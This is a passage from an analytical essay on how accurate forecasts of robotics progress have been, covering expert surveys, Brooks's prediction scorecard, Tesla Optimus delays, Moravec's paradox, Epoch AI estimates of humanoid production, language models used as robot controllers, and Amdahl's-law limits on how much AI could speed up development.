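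That looks good mainly because the LEGO forecast was not yet due. With the extra year, the ten-year dates arrive in mid-2027, when the panel's forecasts are 90% for laundry and 50% for LEGO. If robots have done neither by then, the average for the two tasks rises to 0.53, about twice as bad as answering 50% to everything. Two tasks are very few to judge a panel on, but the panel considered no other manipulation tasks.

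Later surveys still put laundry folding years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 16 researchers gave a median chance of 55% that AI would fold laundry by 2029. The 2022 panel predicted 2027, five years away, when forecasts in 2016 had already put it five or six years away.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a distance that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, whatever year it is. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. His best evidence is that the 2022 panel expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although an AI had beaten a former champion in 2019. Between the two surveys, the typical date across all 32 tasks moved three years later, with laundry moving 5.5 years and LEGO only one. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler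 and colleagues compare the dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and find that 15 had moved later.

Small changes in the question also had large effects. In 2023, respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task said in 17 years, on average. Respondents asked to give probabilities for set years gave answers that implied 34 years. People with firm views would not give such different answers, so a single median date from these surveys deserves little weight.

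### Wiring a house and proving the Riemann hypothesis

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 250 of whom considered each task. They expected AI to be able to wire a house ten years before it could solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. One of these is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Respondents expected a problem of this kind to take AI 27 years, but AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, three years after the survey, and no robot has yet come close to wiring a house.

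The 2050 forecast still looks far too late. But the survey asked for a solution without further human input, so a strict judge would want to know how much people steered the work.

The 2016 panel got the order even more wrong. It expected robots to fold laundry as fast as shop staff in 5.6 years and to assemble LEGO sets in 8.4. It expected AI to take 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and 43.4 years to routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish. AI has plainly come much closer to proving such theorems routinely than to assembling a thousand-piece LEGO set, though whether it has reached that point is open to argument.

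The respondents may have judged difficulty by how hard people find each task. Many people can train as electricians, while the Riemann hypothesis had defeated the best mathematicians for more than 160 years. Inexperience with robots may also have misled the respondents, most of whom worked on machine learning. But roboticists may not have done much better. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which roboticists expected human-level AI in 2065 and other AI experts in 2061. That question was about AI in general, so it doesn't show how well roboticists would have forecast progress on laundry.

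### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He labelled them "NET" (no earlier than a given year), "BY" (by a given year) or "NIML" (not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050).

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his predictions held up "pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall. Many people had thought them very pessimistic in 2018. This is useful evidence about the mood of the time, though the way the labels work weakens it somewhat.

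A "no earlier than" (NET) claim is wrong only if the event happens before the stated year. Suppose a forecaster believes that a capable robot hand has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2037 and a 90% chance by 2050. If those beliefs are sound, "no earlier than 2030" will be right nine times in ten, while "in 2037" will nearly always be wrong, even though both come from the same beliefs. A forecaster can make a NET claim as safe as they like by choosing an earlier year. Someone who said in 2016 that robots would fold laundry no earlier than 2017 was right but gave readers no useful information.

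Brooks's predictions are bolder when they give both an earliest and a latest date. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040, which is still an open question. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, he gave 2026 as the earliest year for a laboratory demonstration and 2035 as the earliest for an affordable product. Physical Intelligence's robots cleaned unfamiliar homes in 2025, but they had wheels and could not have climbed steps. Figure tested its humanoid in 30 rented homes in 2026, which is consistent with the prediction. Most of his robotics predictions look right so far, largely because few of them could have failed yet.

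Brooks also grades his own 2018 predictions, colour-coding each as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He has not changed their wording, but in 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that seem to have come much sooner than he predicted but rely on hidden human help.

Waymo's driverless taxis show why this category is both reasonable and convenient. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. They sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe, and so many requests arrived at once that cars blocked some of the junctions. Someone counting rides would call this a driverless service, but someone counting requests for help might not, so an independent judge would have had to choose between the two measures in advance.

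The 2026 scorecard also includes five newer predictions for the decade to January 2036. The one about humanoids is that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. The dexterity claim will be hard to grade because, although "deployable" rules out laboratory demonstrations, "pathetic" has no threshold. If robots could fold clothes perfectly but not light a match, two honest judges might disagree about whether the claim was correct.

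Brooks says his biggest surprise was the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9, a rocket that already worked when he made his forecasts. Total launches rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 at the start of 2026, and he calculates that launches grew by 38% a year over those eight years. He had, however, been too optimistic about SpaceX's newer rocket, which did not yet exist.

### Tesla's promises and a sceptic's mistake

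In January 2025 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year, according to *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026), a column on the Chinese site Sina. In January 2026 he admitted that none were doing useful work in a factory. Tesla announced its first robots of mass-production quality, from its plant in Fremont, California, only in October 2026.

Tesla's later dates for Optimus have also moved. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla designed the first Optimus production line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk said in October that this rate was at least a year away, and Tesla did not disclose how many robots it was making. He also put deliveries to outside customers at late 2027, and *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes this to hands, durability and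 AI. In December, Musk put large-scale production at around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

A chief executive's date is partly a target for staff and partly a message to investors, so one would expect it to be optimistic. Musk is also unusually willing to name dates in public, and humanoid makers that say less may be keeping closer to their private plans. Still, his reasons for the delay are informative, because he blamed the problems one would expect from the evidence on reliability and hands rather than a lack of money or demand.

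State of AI, an annual review of the field, made the opposite mistake. It predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. The team counts this as a miss in *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. Investors put about $3 billion into humanoids in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, up from $2.6 billion 19 months earlier. Without that deal, funding would still have grown by around 40%.

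The team thinks its doubts about customers may still prove right. It wrongly assumed that investors would wait for customers, but they were investing because foundation models might make general-purpose robots possible. The team now separates four questions that its forecast had treated as one: what robots can do, whether customers buy again, whether each robot pays for itself, and whether investors will keep investing.

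### Feasibility, reliability and adoption

Sorting forecasts about robots by whether they predicted feasibility, reliability, or adoption resolves much of the disagreement about how accurate they were. Feasibility means some robot can do the job at all. Reliability means it succeeds often enough, and works fast enough, to be useful. Adoption means many people buy it and keep using it.

| Forecast | Mainly about | What happened | Error |
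|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016: laundry by early 2022 | Reliability and speed | Robots fold well in 2026, but slowly | Too early |
| Benjie Holson, 2025: current methods would fail at his household tasks | Feasibility | Robots did most of them within about three months | Too pessimistic |
| Musk, 2025: 10,000 Optimus robots that year | Manufacturing and reliability | No robot doing useful work a year later | Too early |
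| State of AI: humanoid investment would trail off | Funding | It roughly doubled | Too pessimistic |
| IFR, 2024: about 600,000 factory robots installed in 2027 | Adoption of a proven machine | Reached in 2025 | Too late |

In their laundry forecast, the researchers misjudged how long it would take to go from folding towels slowly to matching a shop worker on any garment. The survey framed the forecast in terms of feasibility, but the Berkeley robot was already folding towels in 2010, six years before the survey. The question covered both levels of ability without separating them.

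Holson was too pessimistic about his tasks, but the robots that did them still failed about half the time. A forecast that no household would soon rely on them would have held up. Pessimists have tended to be wrong about whether a robot could do something at all, while optimists have tended to expect dependable performance too soon.

The IFR forecast and the Falcon 9 launches suggest a third pattern, that people underestimate how fast a machine spreads once it works and is profitable. The evidence for this is thin, because Brooks himself picked the Falcon 9 launches as something that had surprised him, and China's building boom explains much of the IFR's underestimate. Five forecasts are also too few to establish any of these patterns, especially since people remember striking misses better than ordinary successes.

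### Can a rule predict which skills come first?

Even if forecasts of dates are unreliable, the order in which robots gain abilities might still be predictable. The best-known rule is Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec set out in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that people find seeing and grasping easy because the senses and movement have evolved over about a billion years, while abstract thought has evolved over perhaps less than 100,000.

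Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, built a fuller argument on this in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). A brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take around 100 terabytes to record at one byte each, but he estimates that the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. Evolution therefore can't have set these connections directly and can only have shaped the brain's design and the way it learns.

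Next comes a comparison of computing power. Erdil puts the brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a person lives about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

The largest AI systems have already been trained with at least that much, and on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. If people are still better at a skill, their brains must learn it more efficiently. Evolution would have produced this efficiency mainly for old skills that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving fit that description much better than algebra does.

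Erdil estimated how much evolution has optimized a skill by comparing average people with the best performers, which doesn't require expertise in biology. Nearly everyone performs well at strongly optimized skills, so the gap is small. A wide gap after equal training suggests that evolution has optimized the skill less and that AI should master it sooner. He therefore expected AI to master the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and writing and music early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. He called this picture speculative.

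Erdil's forecasts about wiring and the Riemann hypothesis were better than those 2,778 researchers had made a year earlier. He had an advantage because language models were already improving quickly at mathematics and code by December 2024. The order was partly visible by then, so the result supports the rule but is not a clean test of it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects the rule altogether. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it. A test would compare how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them. They ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and mostly avoid those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so a paradox appears whether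 or not difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are related in general.

He also thinks the rule gives false comfort about robots. People cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning made it far better at recognising objects. The main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec wrote his book. Something similar could happen in robotics with little warning.

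Narayanan is right that Moravec's paradox has never had a fair test, and the surveys contain a small example of the selection he describes. The 2016 and 2022 panels expected the video game Angry Birds to be among the first tasks AI would master, but it still had not done so in 2023, probably because few strong laboratories were trying. His objection matters less when comparing mathematical proof with robot manipulation. Researchers have worked hard on both, with a great deal of money behind each, so neglect can't explain why proof came so far ahead of manipulation.

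Narayanan has a different explanation for some of that gap. AI does well where it can make millions of attempts and get quick, accurate feedback, as in chess, and badly where it can't, as in legal argument. Mathematical proof suits AI because a computer can check each step. A robot wiring a house gets slow feedback, and its mistakes can start a fire. His explanation predicts the same order as Erdil's rule without appealing to evolution. Narayanan had not expected it to apply so widely, though, since he also described AI that could replace human expertise in scientific research as very much unsolved.

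Walking helps to separate the two accounts. Animals walked long before any of them used tools, so evolution has had much longer to refine walking. If evolutionary age alone decided the order in which robots learn skills, they should have found walking harder than handling objects, but they learned to walk well first. Quick feedback explains this easily, since walking is much easier to simulate than grasping. Erdil can explain it too, because his rule also says that AI masters a skill sooner when it can train on much more data than a person gets. But that explanation relies on the amount of data, and evolution adds little to the forecast.

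The rules also differ on how suddenly robots could improve. Under Erdil's rule, plumbing stays hard for robots because human brains have a deep advantage at it, but under Narayanan's, that advantage could vanish quickly if someone found a plentiful source of accurate practice, as happened with images. Yang and colleagues found faster progress since June 2026, which is the kind of change Narayanan warns about, but they measured it in simulation, where practice was already plentiful.

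## How quickly could capable robots spread, and could AI speed this up?

Even if robots could do most manual work tomorrow, companies would still have to build them, and customers would have to buy, install and maintain them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that a surge of demand at the end of 2027 could have factories making between 1.5 and 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Billions of people do physical work, and even at 10 million a year, building a billion robots would take a century. AI could shorten this by speeding up the engineering, and eventually robots could build other robots. How much that helps depends on how much of the work has to happen in the physical world.

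### Brooks's four time scales

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks separates four processes that run at very different speeds and says forecasters often confuse them.

| Process | How long it takes, by Brooks's estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks: first model in 1943, breakthrough with images in 2012 |
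| Hype | Months | Adverts for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix began in 1969; Microsoft adopted Linux, a free version, in 2012 |
| Change to the whole economy | More than 50 years of continuous deployment | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

Brooks says that once a technology works in the laboratory, new variations on the same idea arrive about every six months, and the whole field seems to move at that pace. Robot policies are at about that stage. The best success rate on RoboDojo's real-robot tasks nearly tripled between August and November 2026, but that is weak evidence about how soon hospitals or builders will buy the robots.

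The durations are less reliable than the categories. Brooks chose the examples, and he doesn't count them all from the same point. Deployment is supposed to run from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, but the count for Unix starts when Bell Labs began writing it. Brooks's own company, iRobot, was also much faster than the rule, going from no robots in American homes to more than 3 million in about five years.

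A reader asked Brooks whether AI might be shortening these cycles, perhaps to ten years. Brooks answered that people in all the earlier examples had also believed their time was different. That is a fair warning about a common bias, but it doesn't address any specific reason to think AI will change the pace.

### From a Munich motorway to 4,000 taxis

Self-driving cars are Brooks's main example of slow hardware. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns's car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. Twenty years later the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars on mock city streets, persuaded many people that such cars could be practical. In 2012 Brooks rode in a Google prototype that drove onto a highway and safely back to the office. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States.

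By September 2026, Waymo was serving 15 large cities and giving more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It had 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The fleet had 3,000 cars in February, so it was doubling about every 19 months. To meet its plan, Waymo would have to double the fleet every six months. Even 20,000 cars would be only about one in every 14,500 vehicles on American roads.

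This history fits Brooks's scales quite well. Research took about 20 years, and 14 years after that ride with Google the cars are still rare. But Brooks has underestimated the recent pace. In mid-2026, he expected Waymo to reach ten large cities that year and could not see it reaching 50 during 2027 (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). Waymo had passed ten by September. Brooks may still be right about the 50, but Waymo would now have to slightly more than triple its number of cities to get there, rather than quintuple it.

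Waymo's cars also still depend on people. Brooks counts three groups: customer-service agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can give a car instructions, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. In February the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 weekly rides, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, and less than two minutes of an assistant's time on duty per ride, including time spent waiting. Waymo says the assistants don't drive the cars but answer questions from the cars' software, which can reject their advice.

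*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies it covers refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, so the software doesn't always reject bad advice. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars directly at up to 10 miles an hour. Operating costs depend on empty miles as well as the number of helpers per car. Nearly half the miles that Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

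Driverless cars are probably too pessimistic a guide to how quickly some robots could spread, and too optimistic for others. A driverless car can kill someone on its first day, so companies and regulators wanted strong evidence of safety before allowing it on the road. A robot that folds towels can start work while it still gets 1% of them wrong. But driving is navigation, which is easier to simulate than manipulation. A remote assistant can also guide a car through a junction with a few words, while a dropped plate needs a person on site, as does a Waymo car whose door has been left open.

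### How many robots could factories make?

Denain and Rivière first estimate factory output in 2025 and how long it took to double on the trend since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

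If the trend in humanoid production continued until 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection because the trend starts from a few hundred robots and because most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. Those purchases are weak evidence of demand for robots that do useful work.

To estimate how quickly output could grow if robots suddenly became very useful, they look at wars. Let *m* be the factor by which output grows in a year. For American fighter planes, *m* rose from 1.25 to 2.8 when the country mobilised for the Second World War. For American tanks it rose from 2.57 to 4.47, and for Soviet tanks from 1.32 to 1.91. The growth factor itself therefore increased by between 1.4 and 2.2 times. The time that output takes to double, in months, is

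doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

Four-legged robots now have an *m* of about 2.3. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2 to 5.1, which would cut the doubling time from ten months to between five and seven. Denain and Rivière round this to five to eight. The same method gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027.

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out the extremes of the list it is based on. American output of synthetic rubber was flat before the war and then grew 4.65-fold a year, while world output of small attack drones sped up by a factor of only 1.2 after the war in Ukraine began. It is hard to know which case is the better guide to robots. A wartime government can order car plants to make tanks, but a machine that could replace manual workers would attract far more private money than rubber did.

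Their other method looks at what a robot factory needs. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is no object. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. They estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, so 10 million a year would need

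10,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take some 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, which is not many for a large industry. The 0.09 comes from a target that Agility Robotics set for its factory in Oregon, cut by 40% for caution. The factory actually makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, at least 12 times fewer than the estimate assumes. But car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so the figure is plausible for a mature factory.

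The parts most likely to run short are reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million a year of one type, planetary reducers, and a humanoid in Epoch AI's parts list uses six, so

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

if every planetary reducer went into a humanoid. A second type, common in elbows, gives the same ceiling. Cameras, by contrast, come off production lines at 7 billion a year. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to reach at least four times today's level by 2030, and 10 to 30 times under a surge of demand, because making reducers takes precision but not the clean rooms that computer chips need. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and hands like that could triple the number of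 reducers per robot.

Taking factories and parts together, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion and robots don't yet help build robots.

### Who buys humanoids now

Humanoid makers are still far from those limits, although their sales are growing fast. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global, a rival firm, counted about 19,100, more than 97% of them made by Chinese companies. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports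 that a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. These counts differ enough that comparing a low one for one year with a high one for the next would overstate growth.

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint, bringing the year's total so far above 38,000 (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). Counterpoint had forecast 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the number in 2025, and the makers will probably exceed the forecast.

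More than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's first-half count went to entertainment, research and recording data to train other robots, so some of the demand comes from the robot industry itself. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as in shops, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses together took about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while IFR's forecast for 2026 implies that factories installed more than 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same period.

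Industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of SAG's count, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, while service, manufacturing and warehousing add up to only 37% of Counterpoint's. Both firms could be right if SAG counts a robot that a company rents out for stage shows as commercial. Public places have remained the main source of growth since then. HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site, attributes most of the third-quarter increase to theme parks, shops and public venues.

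The warehouse operator GXO is moving cautiously toward using humanoid robots. It has worked with Apptronik, which makes a humanoid called Apollo, since 2024. In November 2026 they announced more trials in working warehouses from 2027, covering picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, GXO intends to start using them in North America in late 2027 and to deploy up to 1,000 over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The plan sets no minimum, and its maximum equals about six days of worldwide humanoid shipments at the third-quarter rate.

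Some manufacturers describe the problem much as Brooks does. AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a laboratory prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September, so it has dealt with at least some of these challenges.

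Market forecasts for 2030 are well below Epoch AI's range. IDC (2026) expects just over 510,000 humanoids to ship that year. The two are compatible because IDC forecasts demand, while Denain and Rivière estimate what factories could supply if demand were almost unlimited. Today's reducer makers could support roughly the number IDC forecasts, so if IDC is right, the supply of parts probably won't be what limits humanoids.

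### Language models that operate robots

The best reason to think this time might be different is that AI has started doing engineers' work. Language models write code and prove theorems. Researchers have also used them to control robots since at least 2023, and in 2026 general models with no robot training outperformed trained policies on several simulated tests.

*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful demonstrations. In its system, RoboScript, a coding agent first writes the robot's basic skills, and software checks that each skill still works when the objects move. A general language model then receives one recorded demonstration of a task and writes plain-text notes about it, such as which part of an object to grasp and from which side. The model practises in a simulator, and after each failure another copy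 of the model revises the notes. The notes can't contain coordinates, so they apply to any scene with the same kinds of object. After practice, the system freezes the notes and is tested on new scenes.

The test has 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Half the attempts take place in tidy scenes, and half in scenes with random textures, lighting, table heights and clutter.

| Controller | Demonstrations per task | Tidy scenes | Randomised scenes | Average |
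|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboScript with GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 83.6% | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| RoboScript with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 77.8% | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| RoboScript with GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| Best trained policy | 50 | 81.5% | 41.8% | 61.7% |

The trained policy did about as well as the language models in tidy scenes. The gap comes from the randomised scenes, where the policy's success rate fell by half while the language models' rate barely fell. The comparison leaves out policies trained on randomised scenes, which would probably have done better there. Practice also helped the language models, whose success rate on ten of the tasks was 69.0% with notes written from the demonstration alone and 78.5% with notes revised in the simulator.

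Fang and colleagues then adapted the notes to a real two-armed robot with a different build. The robot succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts at four simple jobs: pressing a bell, lifting a roller with both arms, moving a playing card and stacking two bowls. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 60% to 86%. Misaligned grippers and errors in measuring depth caused most of the failures. In simulation, the best model also wrongly decided it had finished in more than a quarter of its failed attempts, and unnoticed failures like these cost owners the most.

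Price matters most for the pace of development. Learning all 50 tasks and running 1,000 test attempts cost $1,911 with the best model, or about $38 a task. At that price, a company that once had to record dozens of demonstrations for each new job could try many more jobs. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of how GPT-6 models use robots, describes other systems in which language models write, call and revise their own robot tools.

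These models are still too slow for much real work. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 simulated attempts at tasks that require memory. The top entry on the test's leaderboard, a trained policy, succeeded in 60.8%, and its developers report 75.5% with nine times more training data. But the simulator paused while Astra was thinking, whereas a real glass would keep slipping. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the model used about 23 million tokens per attempt when it controlled the arms directly and about half as many when it shared the work with a trained policy. It also struggled to coordinate the fingers of a many-jointed hand. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) concludes that robots still need fast, precise control that they have learned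 in advance. A language model may therefore be more useful for preparing and supervising robots than for moving their fingers.

### How much could AI speed up development?

Suppose AI makes part of a robotics project much faster and leaves the rest as it was. Let *f* be the share of development time that AI speeds up and *a* the factor by which it does so. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*a* years, so the speed-up is

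S = 1/((1 − f) + f/a)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. The part that AI doesn't speed up limits the total speedup. In robotics, that part includes running robots on real objects, waiting for components, wearing out robot hands to see when they break, and testing with customers. The table applies the formula to the ten years that Brooks allows between a laboratory demonstration and a cheap robot that works 99.9% of the time.

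| Share that stays physical | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly | Ten years shrink to, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 5 years |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3 years |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 | 1 year |

If 30% of the work stays physical and AI can't speed that part up, the work as a whole can go at most about 3.3 times faster. Doing the other 70% ten times faster already makes the whole 2.7 times faster, so further improvements in AI would add little.

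The obvious reply is that companies can speed up the physical work too, by running more robots at once. If parallel trials make it *b* times faster, the formula becomes

S = 1/((1 − f)/b + f/a)

If 30% of the work is physical, *a* is 10 and *b* is 5, the speed-up is 7.7 and the ten years become about 16 months. Reliability trials can run in parallel, so a large fleet can make thousands of attempts within days. But the company has to build the fleet first, and some other tests can't run in parallel. To learn whether a hand lasts five years, engineers can run it harder and for longer each day, but running a thousand hands for a day may not show the faults that appear in the third year.

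Better simulation also helps, by moving work out of the physical share. Fang and colleagues did this by practising in a simulator and using real robots only at the end. But their four real jobs didn't involve tight fits or slippery objects, which simulators still get wrong. If AI also improved the simulators, for example by fitting them to recordings of real contact, the physical share could fall a long way.

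So the argument depends largely on the share of the work that must be done physically and one step at a time. Nobody seems to have measured it. It might be 10% for a start-up that adapts software for existing arms, and 50% or more for a company designing a new hand. The formula also covers development but not deployment. A better policy can reach existing robots quickly, and HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon already runs a new 62-billion-parameter model on 500 of its robots. But GXO's trials, and the safety negotiations that go with them, would take much of 2027 even if Apptronik's engineers worked ten times faster.

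### Robots that build robots

In one of the most dramatic forecasts, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that industry could grow faster and faster once AI and robots can do nearly all the work of making more AI and robots. It calls this an "industrial explosion".

Economists often write output as

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, *A* is productivity and α is capital's share of earnings, about a quarter. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 2^0.25, or 19%. This is why modern economies can't grow quickly just by building more factories. If robots supplied the labour, a country could double *K* and *L* together, and output would double. Any gain in efficiency along the way would make it more than double, and the larger output could pay for the next doubling.

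A rough calculation suggests how quickly robots could double their number. The humanoid Neo costs $20,000. If that whole price ultimately paid for labour at $6 an hour, an invented figure for a low factory wage, building one robot would take about 3,300 hours of work. A robot as capable as a person, working 20 hours a day, could do that work in five or six months. But this ignores the factories, mines and power stations that would also have to double.

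*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds data to this kind of model. More machines at work produce more data, and more data lets machines do more tasks. In the model, growth in either data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but together they make output grow without limit in a finite time. Real output can't do that, so the result is better read as a claim about acceleration than as a forecast.

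A model with a physical bottleneck gives nearly the opposite picture. In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI automates mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after about 92. The 92 comes from assuming that physical work needs 10²¹ computer operations for each hour of human labour, and that the world's AI computing grows by 22% a year:

t = ln(10³⁰ / 10²²) / 0.2 ≈ 92 years

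Here 10³⁰ is the computing needed to do a billion hours of physical work, and 10²² is the amount available at the start. If computing doubled every year instead, the same formula would give about 27 years. The example also assumes that each hour of work takes 10²¹, at least 28 times Erdil's highest estimate of what the brain uses in an hour. The example shows how a bottleneck could delay growth, but its dates depend almost entirely on how fast computing is assumed to grow and how much each hour of work is assumed to need.

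Advocates of the industrial explosion accept that it would start slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, though AI could design the robots and manage the people. Denain and Rivière likewise expect robots to speed up production only after the first few waves of capable robots.

The order in which robots gain skills is a bigger problem for the argument. They have started by handling parcels and towels, but making more robots takes very different work, such as repairing machine tools, laying pipes and wiring new factories. Much of this work is on building sites that nobody has arranged for a robot. Amdahl's law also applies. If people still had to do a tenth of the labour, the same workforce could produce at most ten times as much, after which growth would again depend on adding workers.

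## Which of these lessons apply to AI agents that act only through software?

An AI agent that acts only through software edits files, runs programs and fills in web pages, usually with a language model choosing each step. It has no physical parts to wear out, and a company can copy it in seconds. These advantages help explain why the length of tasks such agents can complete grew from under an hour of human work in early 2025 to about a working week in late 2026. But software agents, like robots, are still unreliable at many tasks they can do. When Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for employees on any task.

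### A code repository and a factory cell

Agents became useful early in programming, probably in part because a code repository, the shared store of a program's files and their history, resembles a factory cell. The agent receives the exact text of every file, so it doesn't have to find anything in a cluttered image. Automatic tests report a pass or a fail, much like the switch that signals that a robot's clamp has closed. The agent works on a separate copy, which protects everyone else as the fence around a robot does. A repository also has an advantage over a cell, because an agent can read the error message and try again when a test fails, while a robot with a jammed part has to wait for a technician.

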